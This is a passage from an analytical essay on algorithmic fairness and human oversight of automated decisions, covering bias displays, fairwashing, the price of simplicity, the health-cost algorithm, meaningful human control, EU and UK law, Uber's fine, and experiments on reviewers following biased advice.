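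The participants then learned that the model's approval rate for women was about 65% of its rate for men, and some also learned which colleges had mostly female students. People who had no chart did not change their decisions significantly. Disclosure led people whose chart showed colleges to approve more women, and it made their decisions more equal. But their decisions were still no more equal than those of people who had received neither a chart nor a disclosure, so the disclosures had roughly undone the harm from the charts. One participant still trusted the model, reasoning that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

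This is close to a direct test of whether transparency lets people detect unfairness. The charts revealed explicit bias but not bias through a proxy. Lenders are more likely to have proxy bias because US law forbids using gender in loan decisions. Noticing the bias also wasn't enough to make people correct it.

The participants were not loan officers. In every condition, their decisions were more equal than the AI's. The charts also made their decisions more accurate, but this was partly because women repaid less often in the records the researchers had edited, so refusing more women counted as more accurate. Someone who took those records at face value could say that the charts had improved lending, but they would seem to have made it worse to someone who thought the records reflected past discrimination.

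Showing gender reduced the disparity in one experiment but increased it in the other. Perhaps people could see that the word "wife" is no evidence that someone is a schoolteacher, but thought that gender might help predict repayment. The loan chart also listed gender alongside reasons that seem legitimate, such as employment status. In addition, Schoeffer and colleagues compared error rates, while Goyal and colleagues compared approval rates.

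Explanations have a mixed record even when fairness is not the issue. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that experiments had generally failed to confirm that explanations help people follow AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that many studies found explanations made people worse at this.

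Measuring only accuracy can hide a loss of human oversight. Suppose a bank's software is right 80% of the time and a loan officer working alone is right 70% of the time. If the software's explanations persuade him to accept every recommendation, his accuracy rises to 80%, but he no longer catches any of its mistakes. If most of those mistakes affect one group of applicants, most of his will too.

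### A display of the AI's possible bias

Another approach is to show people, as they decide, how biased the AI may be. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 Americans with no expertise in parole: twelve each of Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

The participants decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from the COMPAS data. To remove the bias in those records, the researchers copied each criminal history across both sexes and both races, so that every group had reoffended equally often. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart, in an order that varied from person to person. The chart showed how much the AI favoured one ethnic group, and how much each fact about the candidates contributed to that bias.

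For each participant, the researchers calculated the gap between groups on several measures. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points.

| Gap | Alone | AI advice | AI advice and bias display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy, by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Share of candidates denied parole, by race | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Share of non-reoffenders denied parole, by race | 39.6 | 19.8 | 17.0 |

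Gaps were significantly smaller with the display than with unaided judgment on seven of the ten measures tested. Daish and colleagues describe the improvement over the AI advice alone as marginal. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout.

The experiment used simulated AI recommendations, which the researchers balanced to be right half the time for every group. This made them useless on average but unbiased. A random number generator produced the bias displays, half showing high bias and half low, regardless of the advice. Participants therefore had no real AI bias to correct, and the displays could at most have made them more careful about their own. People might find it much harder to resist software that usually gives good advice but errs more often about Black candidates, and Daish and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may differ with a high-performing AI.

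Chance also inflates the average gaps. Each gap is an absolute difference, so chance errors in opposite directions don't cancel out when the researchers average them. Someone who judges four Black and four white candidates and gets three right in one group and two in the other already has a gap of 25 points. If everyone had a 60% chance of judging each candidate correctly, regardless of group, the average accuracy gap would be about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The reported gaps are slightly smaller than that in all three conditions.

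Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not distort the results. But the pattern is what we would expect if the gaps shrank simply because people made more decisions. The accuracy gap between the sexes also shrank about as much as the gap between the races, though the display was only about ethnic bias. Giving people the same number of decisions in each condition would show whether the display itself reduced the gaps. Until someone does that, the study is weak evidence that such displays make decisions fairer.

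The display also lowered participants' usability ratings, from 75.8 out of 100 when they worked alone to 65.2.

### Fairwashing

The researchers in these experiments were trying to inform people, but a company might prefer to mislead them. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines its title term as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. It shows how a company could do this by explaining an unfair model with a simpler and fairer one.

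Their program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of if-then rules that imitate the real model. It tries to make this sum as small as possible:

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × *K*

Disagreement is how often the list and the real model give different answers. Unfairness is the gap in selection rates between two groups, and *K* is the number of rules in the list. Raising β puts more weight on looking fair, and raising λ favours shorter lists. The program produces many lists, and the company picks the one it likes best.

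Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on a model that used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The rates at which the model predicted this for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. The best list agreed with the model for 90.8% of people but had a gap of only 5.8 points. The list for ProPublica's reoffending data was less convincing. It had a racial gap of 8 points, compared with the model's 17, but agreed with the model only 74.8% of the time.

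The trick works because an explanation that is usually right can be wrong about the people who matter most. The lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 360 of 1,000 in group B. A list of rules could match every decision except that it approves another 240 people in group B. The rules would then match 1,760 of 2,000 decisions, or 88%, and approve 60% of each group. The lender could show these rules to an auditor and truthfully say that they describe 88% of its decisions, even though the 240 people would still have no loan.

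An auditor could catch this lender by comparing the rules with its decisions for each group separately, since the rules match all its decisions about group A but only 76% of those about group B. The auditor could do better by ignoring the rules and counting each group's approvals.

Explaining decisions one at a time makes fairwashing easier, because each explanation only has to fit one person and others like her. In the census data, Aïvodji and colleagues looked at 2,634 women whom the model had rejected and for whom similar people in the data showed a gap between men's and women's results. For every one of these women, the program found rules that gave her the same result without such a gap, so she could have received an explanation that looked fair.

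Later work suggests that fairwashing is hard to detect. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that a misleading explanation could also cover people it was not built for, and even work for other models. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that explanations produced afterwards, without access to a model's workings, cannot reliably certify that the model is fair. It also argues that explanations can themselves be unfair, regardless of whether the decisions are fair. For example, a lender's letters might describe the real reasons for its decisions accurately to group A but often wrongly to group B.

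### The price of simplicity

A company could avoid misleading explanations by using a simple model that people can read, as Cynthia Rudin recommends. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplicity can also reduce fairness.

In the model, a college, employer or lender ranks applicants and selects the best. Applicants' true merit depends on their individual features and not on their group, but fewer people in the disadvantaged group have the features that produce high merit. A simple rule ignores some of these features, so it gives people who differ only on the ignored features the same average score.

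Kleinberg and Mullainathan use the example of a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose 200 applicants have the same grades, 100 from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged group. Applicants with strong essays have a true merit of 90, and those with weak essays have 50. Sixty of the advantaged applicants have strong essays, but only 20 of the disadvantaged ones do, because they went to poorer schools. Without essays, the college gives all 200 the average score of 66 and chooses among them by lottery.

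Hiding the essays from the college hurts the 20 disadvantaged applicants who wrote strong ones, because they can no longer show what they can do. It also gives the college a reason to discriminate. Average merit is 74 in the advantaged group and 58 in the disadvantaged group, so the college will now choose better students if it favours the advantaged group. When it could read the essays, the college learned nothing more from knowing an applicant's group.

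Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment on American hiring by Agan and Starr, who found that racial disparities in callbacks grew after "ban-the-box" policies stopped employers from asking about criminal records. Employers who couldn't see an applicant's record may have used race to guess who had one.

The main theorem is that for every simple rule of this kind that groups together people of different merit, some more complex rule does better on both merit and equity. Equity here means the share of places that goes to the disadvantaged group. In the example, the college could admit the 20 disadvantaged applicants with strong essays first and hold the lottery for everyone else. With 100 places, the average merit of admitted applicants would rise from 66 to about 69, and the disadvantaged group's share would rise from 50% to about 56%.

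The theorem doesn't mean that every complex model is fairer than a simple one. If the college read everyone's essays and admitted the 80 applicants with strong ones, only a quarter of those admitted would be disadvantaged, compared with half under the lottery. The improved rule in the example reads only disadvantaged applicants' essays, which many people would object to or consider illegal. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the improvement is. Kleinberg and Mullainathan add that their definition doesn't cover every form of simplicity, or every way to make a model understandable. A lender with a readable formula therefore has no reason to abandon it, but it should check whether the formula leaves out facts that could have shown the merit of creditworthy people in group B.

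### Looking at results

The clearest success for transparency came from data about outcomes. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex needs. The researchers had its scores for 49,618 patients at one academic hospital, 6,079 of them Black and the rest white, and could compare the scores with how ill the patients were.

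Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues traced this to the algorithm predicting the cost of a patient's care rather than how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

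An explanation of one patient's score would probably not have revealed any of this. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one patient's care cost $10,000 last year and the other's cost $7,000 because he struggled to get appointments. The algorithm correctly predicts that his care will cost less again and ranks him lower. An accurate explanation of his score would include his low past costs, which sounds reasonable, but not his race.

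According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, conventional validation would also have missed the problem, because the algorithm was good at predicting costs. Doctors were also poorly placed to notice it because, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, they see one patient at a time and cannot judge how a system performs across a population. That review gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

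The health-care study also went further than the audits of face-classification software, because access to the data revealed the cause of the disparity and pointed to a remedy, which was to predict something closer to need. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was much fairer and more accurate, but notes that the findings concern one algorithm at one medical centre and may not apply elsewhere. The 46.5% is also an estimate of who would qualify for help, not a count of patients who received it after a change.

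*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a later method meant to make such problems easier to find, and tests it on the health-cost case. With data on 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, the method could show that cost was a biased target and help choose a fairer one. A hospital with few patients could therefore run the check before training a model. But it would need to know each patient's race, the kind of information that was often missing from New York's hiring audits.

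## What human control is

Finding that an algorithm ranks Black patients too low helps them only if someone can change the ranking or how the hospital uses it. One way to get that control is human oversight, in which a person is assigned to monitor a system or review its outputs. The loan officer who reviews the bank's refusals has this role, but he seldom changes a result.

### Four ways to intervene

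The loan officer approves decisions one at a time. With forty files in an eight-hour day, he has twelve minutes for each. He can learn things about an applicant that the model didn't have, but he sees too few cases to notice that the model treats one group worse.

A bank could instead let the software decide and have someone monitor it. Suppose an update from the supplier raises the refusal rate for applicants under 25 from 30% to 50%. A risk manager who watches the daily figures could spot this the next morning and switch the software off. She wouldn't know which of the refused applicants deserved a loan, so somebody would have to review their files.

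Managers also control the system by setting its aims and limits. Suppose 1,000 of this year's applicants have an estimated chance of default between 10% and 14%. Managers could approve all of them by raising the cut-off from 10% to 14%, while the loan officer would have to override the software 1,000 times.

A person can also hear appeals. That person may have more time for each case and can learn new facts from the applicant, such as the hospital stay. But appeals help only the people who make them. If the bank wrongly refuses 200 people and ten appeal, at least 190 mistakes remain.

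The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, thinks oversight of a running system can matter most, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect (*TechDispatch #2/2025*). This is plausible for an email an AI agent is about to send, but less so for a bank's lending cut-off, where the harm comes from thousands of refusals that each look reasonable.

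### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners endorsed it before anyone had worked out in detail what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a definition that also covers civilian systems such as self-driving cars. It adapts a theory of moral responsibility in which a person controls an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A woman whose phobia keeps her indoors while somebody outside needs help lacks this control, because she may see a good reason to go out but can't act on it.

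Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition of human control has two necessary conditions. The tracking condition is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. To check this, we have to ask what the system would have done if the reasons or the facts had been different. They describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. So a system can produce good results for a long time without tracking what its users care about.

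The tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person who helps design or use it. That person must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and also that people may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. It isn't enough for one person to understand the system and another to understand the responsibility. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think only the commanders are responsible, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition.

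The loan officer's case shows how both conditions can fail even with a person "in the loop". Suppose the bank's policy is that payments missed through serious illness should not count against an applicant. The woman's record shows the missed payments but not the hospital stay, so her score would be 12% whether she had been ill or careless. The officer could correct for this, but he has no time to ask her why she missed them. The bank would have refused her either way, so the refusal didn't track the bank's own reason.

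Tracing also fails, even though the officer signs the file. The officer doesn't know what drove the estimate. The supplier's engineers know that their data leave out why people missed payments, but they consider refusals the bank's responsibility. The bank's managers accept that responsibility but believe the score already captures everything important.

Both conditions could hold at a lender where nobody approves individual loans. Suppose its form asks applicants to explain any missed payments, and its software disregards those explained by a hospital letter and refers anything unusual to a member of staff. The head of lending has checked that changing these facts changes the decisions. She knows the error rates for different groups and accepts that she will have to answer for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that people could keep self-driving cars under control by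 giving them separate lanes if the cars can't yet deal safely with cyclists. In the military case, some critics of autonomous weapons disagree and insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

Control in this sense doesn't guarantee good results. A commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, satisfies both conditions. A bank manager also satisfies them if she knows that her software refuses creditworthy people in group B more often and keeps it because it is profitable, since the software does what she wants and she knows what it does.

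*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes two later refinements. One is the argument that the reasons a system tracks must be good ones, not just whatever reasons motivate its user. By this standard, the bank manager would not count as being in control. The standard would also make fairness part of the definition of control, which would make it harder to find out whether control leads to fairness.

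The other refinement separates reasons close to an action from more distant ones. Suppose a woman who is saving for a deposit lets her AI agent place grocery orders of up to $80 each without asking. If it places six $75 orders in a week, each order follows her instruction, but together they spend $450 that she meant to save.

### What an overseer needs

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole organisation and its software. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions that are all necessary for an individual overseer to reduce the risks of an AI system.

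| Condition | What the overseer needs | The loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that would make a real difference | He can override a refusal, with a justification and a signature |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise the risk and choose the right action | He sees the score but not what drove it |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | He has forty files to get through |
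| Fitting intentions | The intention to reduce risks while giving other interests their due | He may mainly want to avoid trouble |

A stop button that doesn't work gives an overseer no causal power, but a working option gives him some, even if it is unattractive to use. So the officer has some power over the result. He mainly lacks knowledge and attention, and a second override button from the bank would not give him either.

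People can have the wrong intentions without being malicious. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who has to guard against unfairness and also invite only the best candidates to interview. If she can correct an unfair result only by inviting people whose applications look weaker, her two duties conflict. The loan officer would face the same conflict if the bank judged him by how few of his borrowers defaulted.

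According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. An officer who couldn't have known what was wrong with a score therefore isn't responsible for the refusal, and a bank that blames him is using him as a moral crumple zone. Overseers may sense this themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), those with no meaningful choice felt less connected to a drone crash than those who had one.

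The four conditions are almost true by definition, since a person who can reduce a risk, knows how, is able to act and wants to will usually do it. We can't tell from them how many overseers meet all four, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. But the conditions are useful for working out what to fix. For example, explanations might improve the officer's knowledge but would leave him with less time per file. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the same conditions to job design, and recommends stimulating work and some autonomy so that overseers stay attentive.

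### Three reasons to expect fairer decisions

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, find three claims in the literature about how oversight could make AI fairer.

One argument for human control is that people correct the software's errors and biases. For instance, when European authorities use software to look for possible criminals among airline passengers, police officers review its results before deciding whether to investigate anyone further. The usual objections are that reviewers trust the software too much, have too little time or know too little to challenge it. The argument also depends on the reviewer having different biases from the software. A loan officer who underrates applicants from group B won't notice the error when a model underrates them too.

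Another claim is that oversight provides someone to answer for the result. Software can't compensate a victim or be deterred by a penalty, so a person or a company has to be responsible. But that doesn't require an overseer. The Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's mistake without having to find an employee who had supervised the chatbot. Appointing an overseer may even make things worse if the blame stops with the employee, whom Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi call "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain".

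The last claim is that human control allows for empathy. A teacher may talk to a student who keeps doing badly, learn that he is caring for his siblings, and give him more time. Software that applies the same standard to everyone would just record another low mark.

This seems right, and it is the best argument for letting somebody hear from the loan applicant about her hospital stay. But people don't feel equal empathy for everyone. Two applicants might have missed payments for the same reason, and the officer might ask only the one who reminds him of his sister. A bank could avoid this by using what its officers learn to change its application form. If the form asked every applicant about missed payments, one officer's empathy would also benefit people he never meets.

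### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

Green's argument starts from research suggesting that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. If that is right, a rule requiring human oversight offers false reassurance. A government can adopt a flawed algorithm that it wouldn't allow to decide alone by assigning an official to oversee it. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but described it as only a "second opinion" when people objected.

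Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores when sentencing, provided they used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. The court's position is less odd than he suggests, since appeal courts often uphold a decision when the disputed evidence made no difference to it. But the ruling gives judges little idea of how much a score may influence their sentences.

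Green argues that oversight rules also shift blame. In 2020 it emerged that Detroit police had arrested a Black man because of a plainly incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The investigators were at fault, but the chief and the companies had chosen to put the system into use, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

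Green proposes requiring public agencies to justify an algorithm in two stages before adopting it. He doesn't want algorithms to decide alone.

In the first stage, the agency explains in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision. The proposal would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the algorithm's role depends on how much individual judgment the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little judgment and the algorithm is trustworthy, it can do most of the work. If the reverse is true, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps. The agency must also test whether people can oversee the algorithm, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the staff who would use it.

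In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can reject it. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

Sterz and colleagues reply that we shouldn't dismiss oversight before working out what makes it effective. They regard the evidence as mixed and point to cases in which operators caught a system's errors. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Green would allow oversight that has passed a test. Unlike them, though, Green would presume that oversight doesn't work until an agency shows that it does, which is reasonable when the agency wants to use the algorithm on people who can't refuse.

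His alternative also has weaknesses. It still relies on people, and a council could approve a long technical report as carelessly as a loan officer approves a refusal. It was designed for governments, and no elected body votes on a bank's software. It can't replace appeals either, since nobody reviewing the software in advance could know about one applicant's hospital stay.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that oversight is unreliable and argues that improving it depends on how the professionals who use a system deal with one another, with its developers and with the people it affects. For example, loan officers who discussed their cases might find that each had seen a few refusals caused by illness, and could then ask the supplier to change the model. An officer working alone would probably think his case was a one-off. Her essay is theoretical, and nobody has yet shown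 that organisations that apply it treat people more fairly.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The restriction doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Green points out that the word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person who merely signs off on the decisions.

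Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, human review of a decision must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, as Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi report.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a human review is a token gesture. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the software too often. Suppose the software gets 950 of 1,000 decisions right. An excellent reviewer would override the 50 wrong ones. A reviewer who overrode 50 decisions at random would, on average, correct two or three mistakes and spoil about 47 good decisions. Both reviewers would have an override rate of 5%, so a regulator would have to look at which decisions each one changed to tell them apart.

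The SCHUFA ruling of 2023 treats a credit score itself as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court didn't specify how often a lender must follow the score to meet this test, so a bank that departed from the score in one case out of five would be hard to classify.

The EU's AI Act describes the overseer's job in more detail. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties apply to lending and hiring only from December 2027.

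These requirements cover most of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary, but they find little in the Act about the overseer's intentions. They also point out that Article 14 mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. The loan officer could understand what a 12% risk means without knowing that the data left out the reasons for missed payments.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi complain, more practically, that the Act doesn't expressly require the developer and deployer to plan oversight together beforehand, even though the developer decides which measures a system needs and the deployer knows where and on whom it will be used. The Act's measures are also mainly technical. The developer could provide a clear screen and an easy override, and the bank could still give its officer forty files a day. A regulator might find that this isn't the "necessary support", but the Act sets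 no minimum time for a review.

These duties have not yet taken effect, and the older protection in Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite it so that a company could automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March 2026 the network reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a first compromise text among the member states left out the change. That text was a negotiating draft, so it didn't settle the final law.

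The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU but has since loosened them. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally lets organisations automate significant decisions, as long as they inform people and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A British lender therefore has less need to have a person review each decision before it takes effect, and applicants depend more on appeals.

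### Uber's blocked drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 of the GDPR and for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions. Only one GDPR fine has been larger, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

The case began when a human rights group took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator, CNIL. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped the violations, according to a summary from the EU's data protection board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

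Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. The Dutch authority found that it also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some of them permanently. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that these were automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". They had significant effects because a blocked driver can't earn money through the platform.

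Uber called the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. The company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also said that few drivers were affected, since it had deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

That last figure covers only one of the five years and leaves out everyone the software suspended on suspicion of fraud, so dividing the fine by it, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, overstates the amount per driver affected. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover in 2025, which makes a fine matter to a large company but has little to do with how much each driver lost.

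The courts may have to settle the factual question of whether Uber automated permanent deactivations. Uber's point about disputes is weaker, because under Article 22 the chance to contest a decision is a safeguard for automated decisions that an exception already allows, and it doesn't make other automated decisions lawful. There is a reasonable case for letting software suspend an account for an hour while a person checks for fraud, much as a bank's software may block a stolen card, but that case gets weaker with each day the driver goes without work.

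The regulators' statements don't give the number of drivers Uber blocked by mistake, or compare different groups of drivers. Uber committed the breach by leaving people out of the decision, and it would have been a breach even if every suspicion had been correct. A human reviewer might not have helped the drivers with low ratings much. If passengers gave lower ratings to drivers with foreign accents, an employee who saw only the average rating could not have known.

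Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

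## Does human control make outcomes fairer?

If the lender with groups A and B has people review its refusals, the effect on fairness depends on which refusals the reviewers overturn. The software approves 540 of the 600 creditworthy applicants in group A and 300 of the 400 in group B. The table shows how different reviewers would change each group's true positive rate.

| What the reviewers do | Group A | Group B | Gap |
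|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every refusal | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Rescue 60 creditworthy people in group B | 90% | 90% | None |
| Rescue 30 creditworthy people in group A | 95% | 75% | 20 points |
| Overturn a tenth of all refusals at random | 91% | 77.5% | 13.5 points |

If automation bias leads reviewers to accept everything, the software's gap remains, as in the first row. Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. If reviewers question refusals in group A but readily believe those in group B, the lender gets the result in the third row, which is worse than having no reviewers.

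A smaller gap doesn't prove that the reviewers have good judgment. In the last row, reviewers who overturn refusals at random narrow the gap slightly, but they approve 88 people who will default along with 16 who will repay.

### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with people who make such decisions for a living. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play applicants. Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job. Each also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

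The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic AI. Those with an AI saw its grade for every fact about each applicant. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told people with the fair AI that relying on it would not. Everyone's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

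The professionals followed the two AIs equally often despite the warning, but they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always taking the advice.

This weak influence still changed who benefited. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the bias against men disappeared but the bias against Italians remained. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against both women and Italians.

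People who had said beforehand that they preferred a certain type of applicant tended to choose that type, and this tendency was equally strong with either AI system or with no AI. This removes one worry about fair AI, that prejudiced people might use its neutral grades as a baseline and discriminate more precisely.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. That is right, but the experiment did not test the AI deciding alone. The generic AI strongly favoured men and the professionals often ignored it, so the professionals probably treated women better than the AI would have on its own. Their oversight seems to have reduced the effect of the AI's bias without removing it, while adding some bias of their own.

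The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They thought they were better than AI at judging an applicant's particular situation. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override it and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. We can't tell from 13 volunteers how common these views are, but the bank's loan officer lacks the same guidance and feedback.

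### Following advice or following a stereotype

Later research found that people can follow a biased AI much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and three colleagues had 528 people screen CVs with help from simulated AI systems that preferred applicants of certain races. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), participants followed even a moderately biased AI up to 90% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that without AI, they chose applicants from the different groups at equal rates. The 90% is a maximum, so it is not directly comparable with the 55% in the Commission's experiment, but in both experiments the AI moved people towards a bias they had not shown on their own.

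Neither experiment shows whether people defer more to software than to a human adviser. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested this in the Netherlands. Participants played members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that supposedly predicted future performance with 95% accuracy. Some participants were told that an algorithm had produced the score, and others that human consultants had.

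The researchers made the score and the written evaluation disagree, so the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation. In the first study, with 605 citizens, 11.5% followed the algorithm's score and 11.9% followed the consultants' score. A second study with 904 citizens also found no significant difference. The studies therefore found no evidence of automation bias, in the sense of trusting a machine over a person. Most people in both studies relied on the written evaluation.

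The second study also gave the teacher with the lowest score either a typically Dutch or a typically Moroccan name. A third study repeated this with civil servants. The table gives the share of participants of Dutch descent who followed the score and let that teacher go.

| Participants | Algorithm, Dutch name | Algorithm, Moroccan name | Consultants, Dutch name | Consultants, Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
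| Citizens, March 2020 | 10.6% | 11.6% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, February 2021 | 5.9% | 2.7% | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across both kinds of advice, 12.3% of the citizens followed a low score for a teacher with a Moroccan name, and 8.6% did so for a teacher with a Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc present this as selective adherence. The evidence is thin, because the difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which doesn't allow for an effect in the other direction. The difference also comes mostly from the consultants' advice. With the algorithm it was one percentage point, although the study was too small to establish that the two kinds of advice differ in their effect.

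The civil servants did the opposite and were less likely to follow a low score for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. They took part weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. A third of them named this case when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no survey of civil servants from before the scandal to compare with. People may also behave better in a questionnaire about discrimination than at work.

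Selective adherence showed up more clearly in American experiments on crime. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would reoffend. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's summary, participants followed a risk score more closely when it was high for a Black defendant or low for a white one. A score could therefore widen the racial gap even if the score itself was unbiased.

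### Bail in Kentucky

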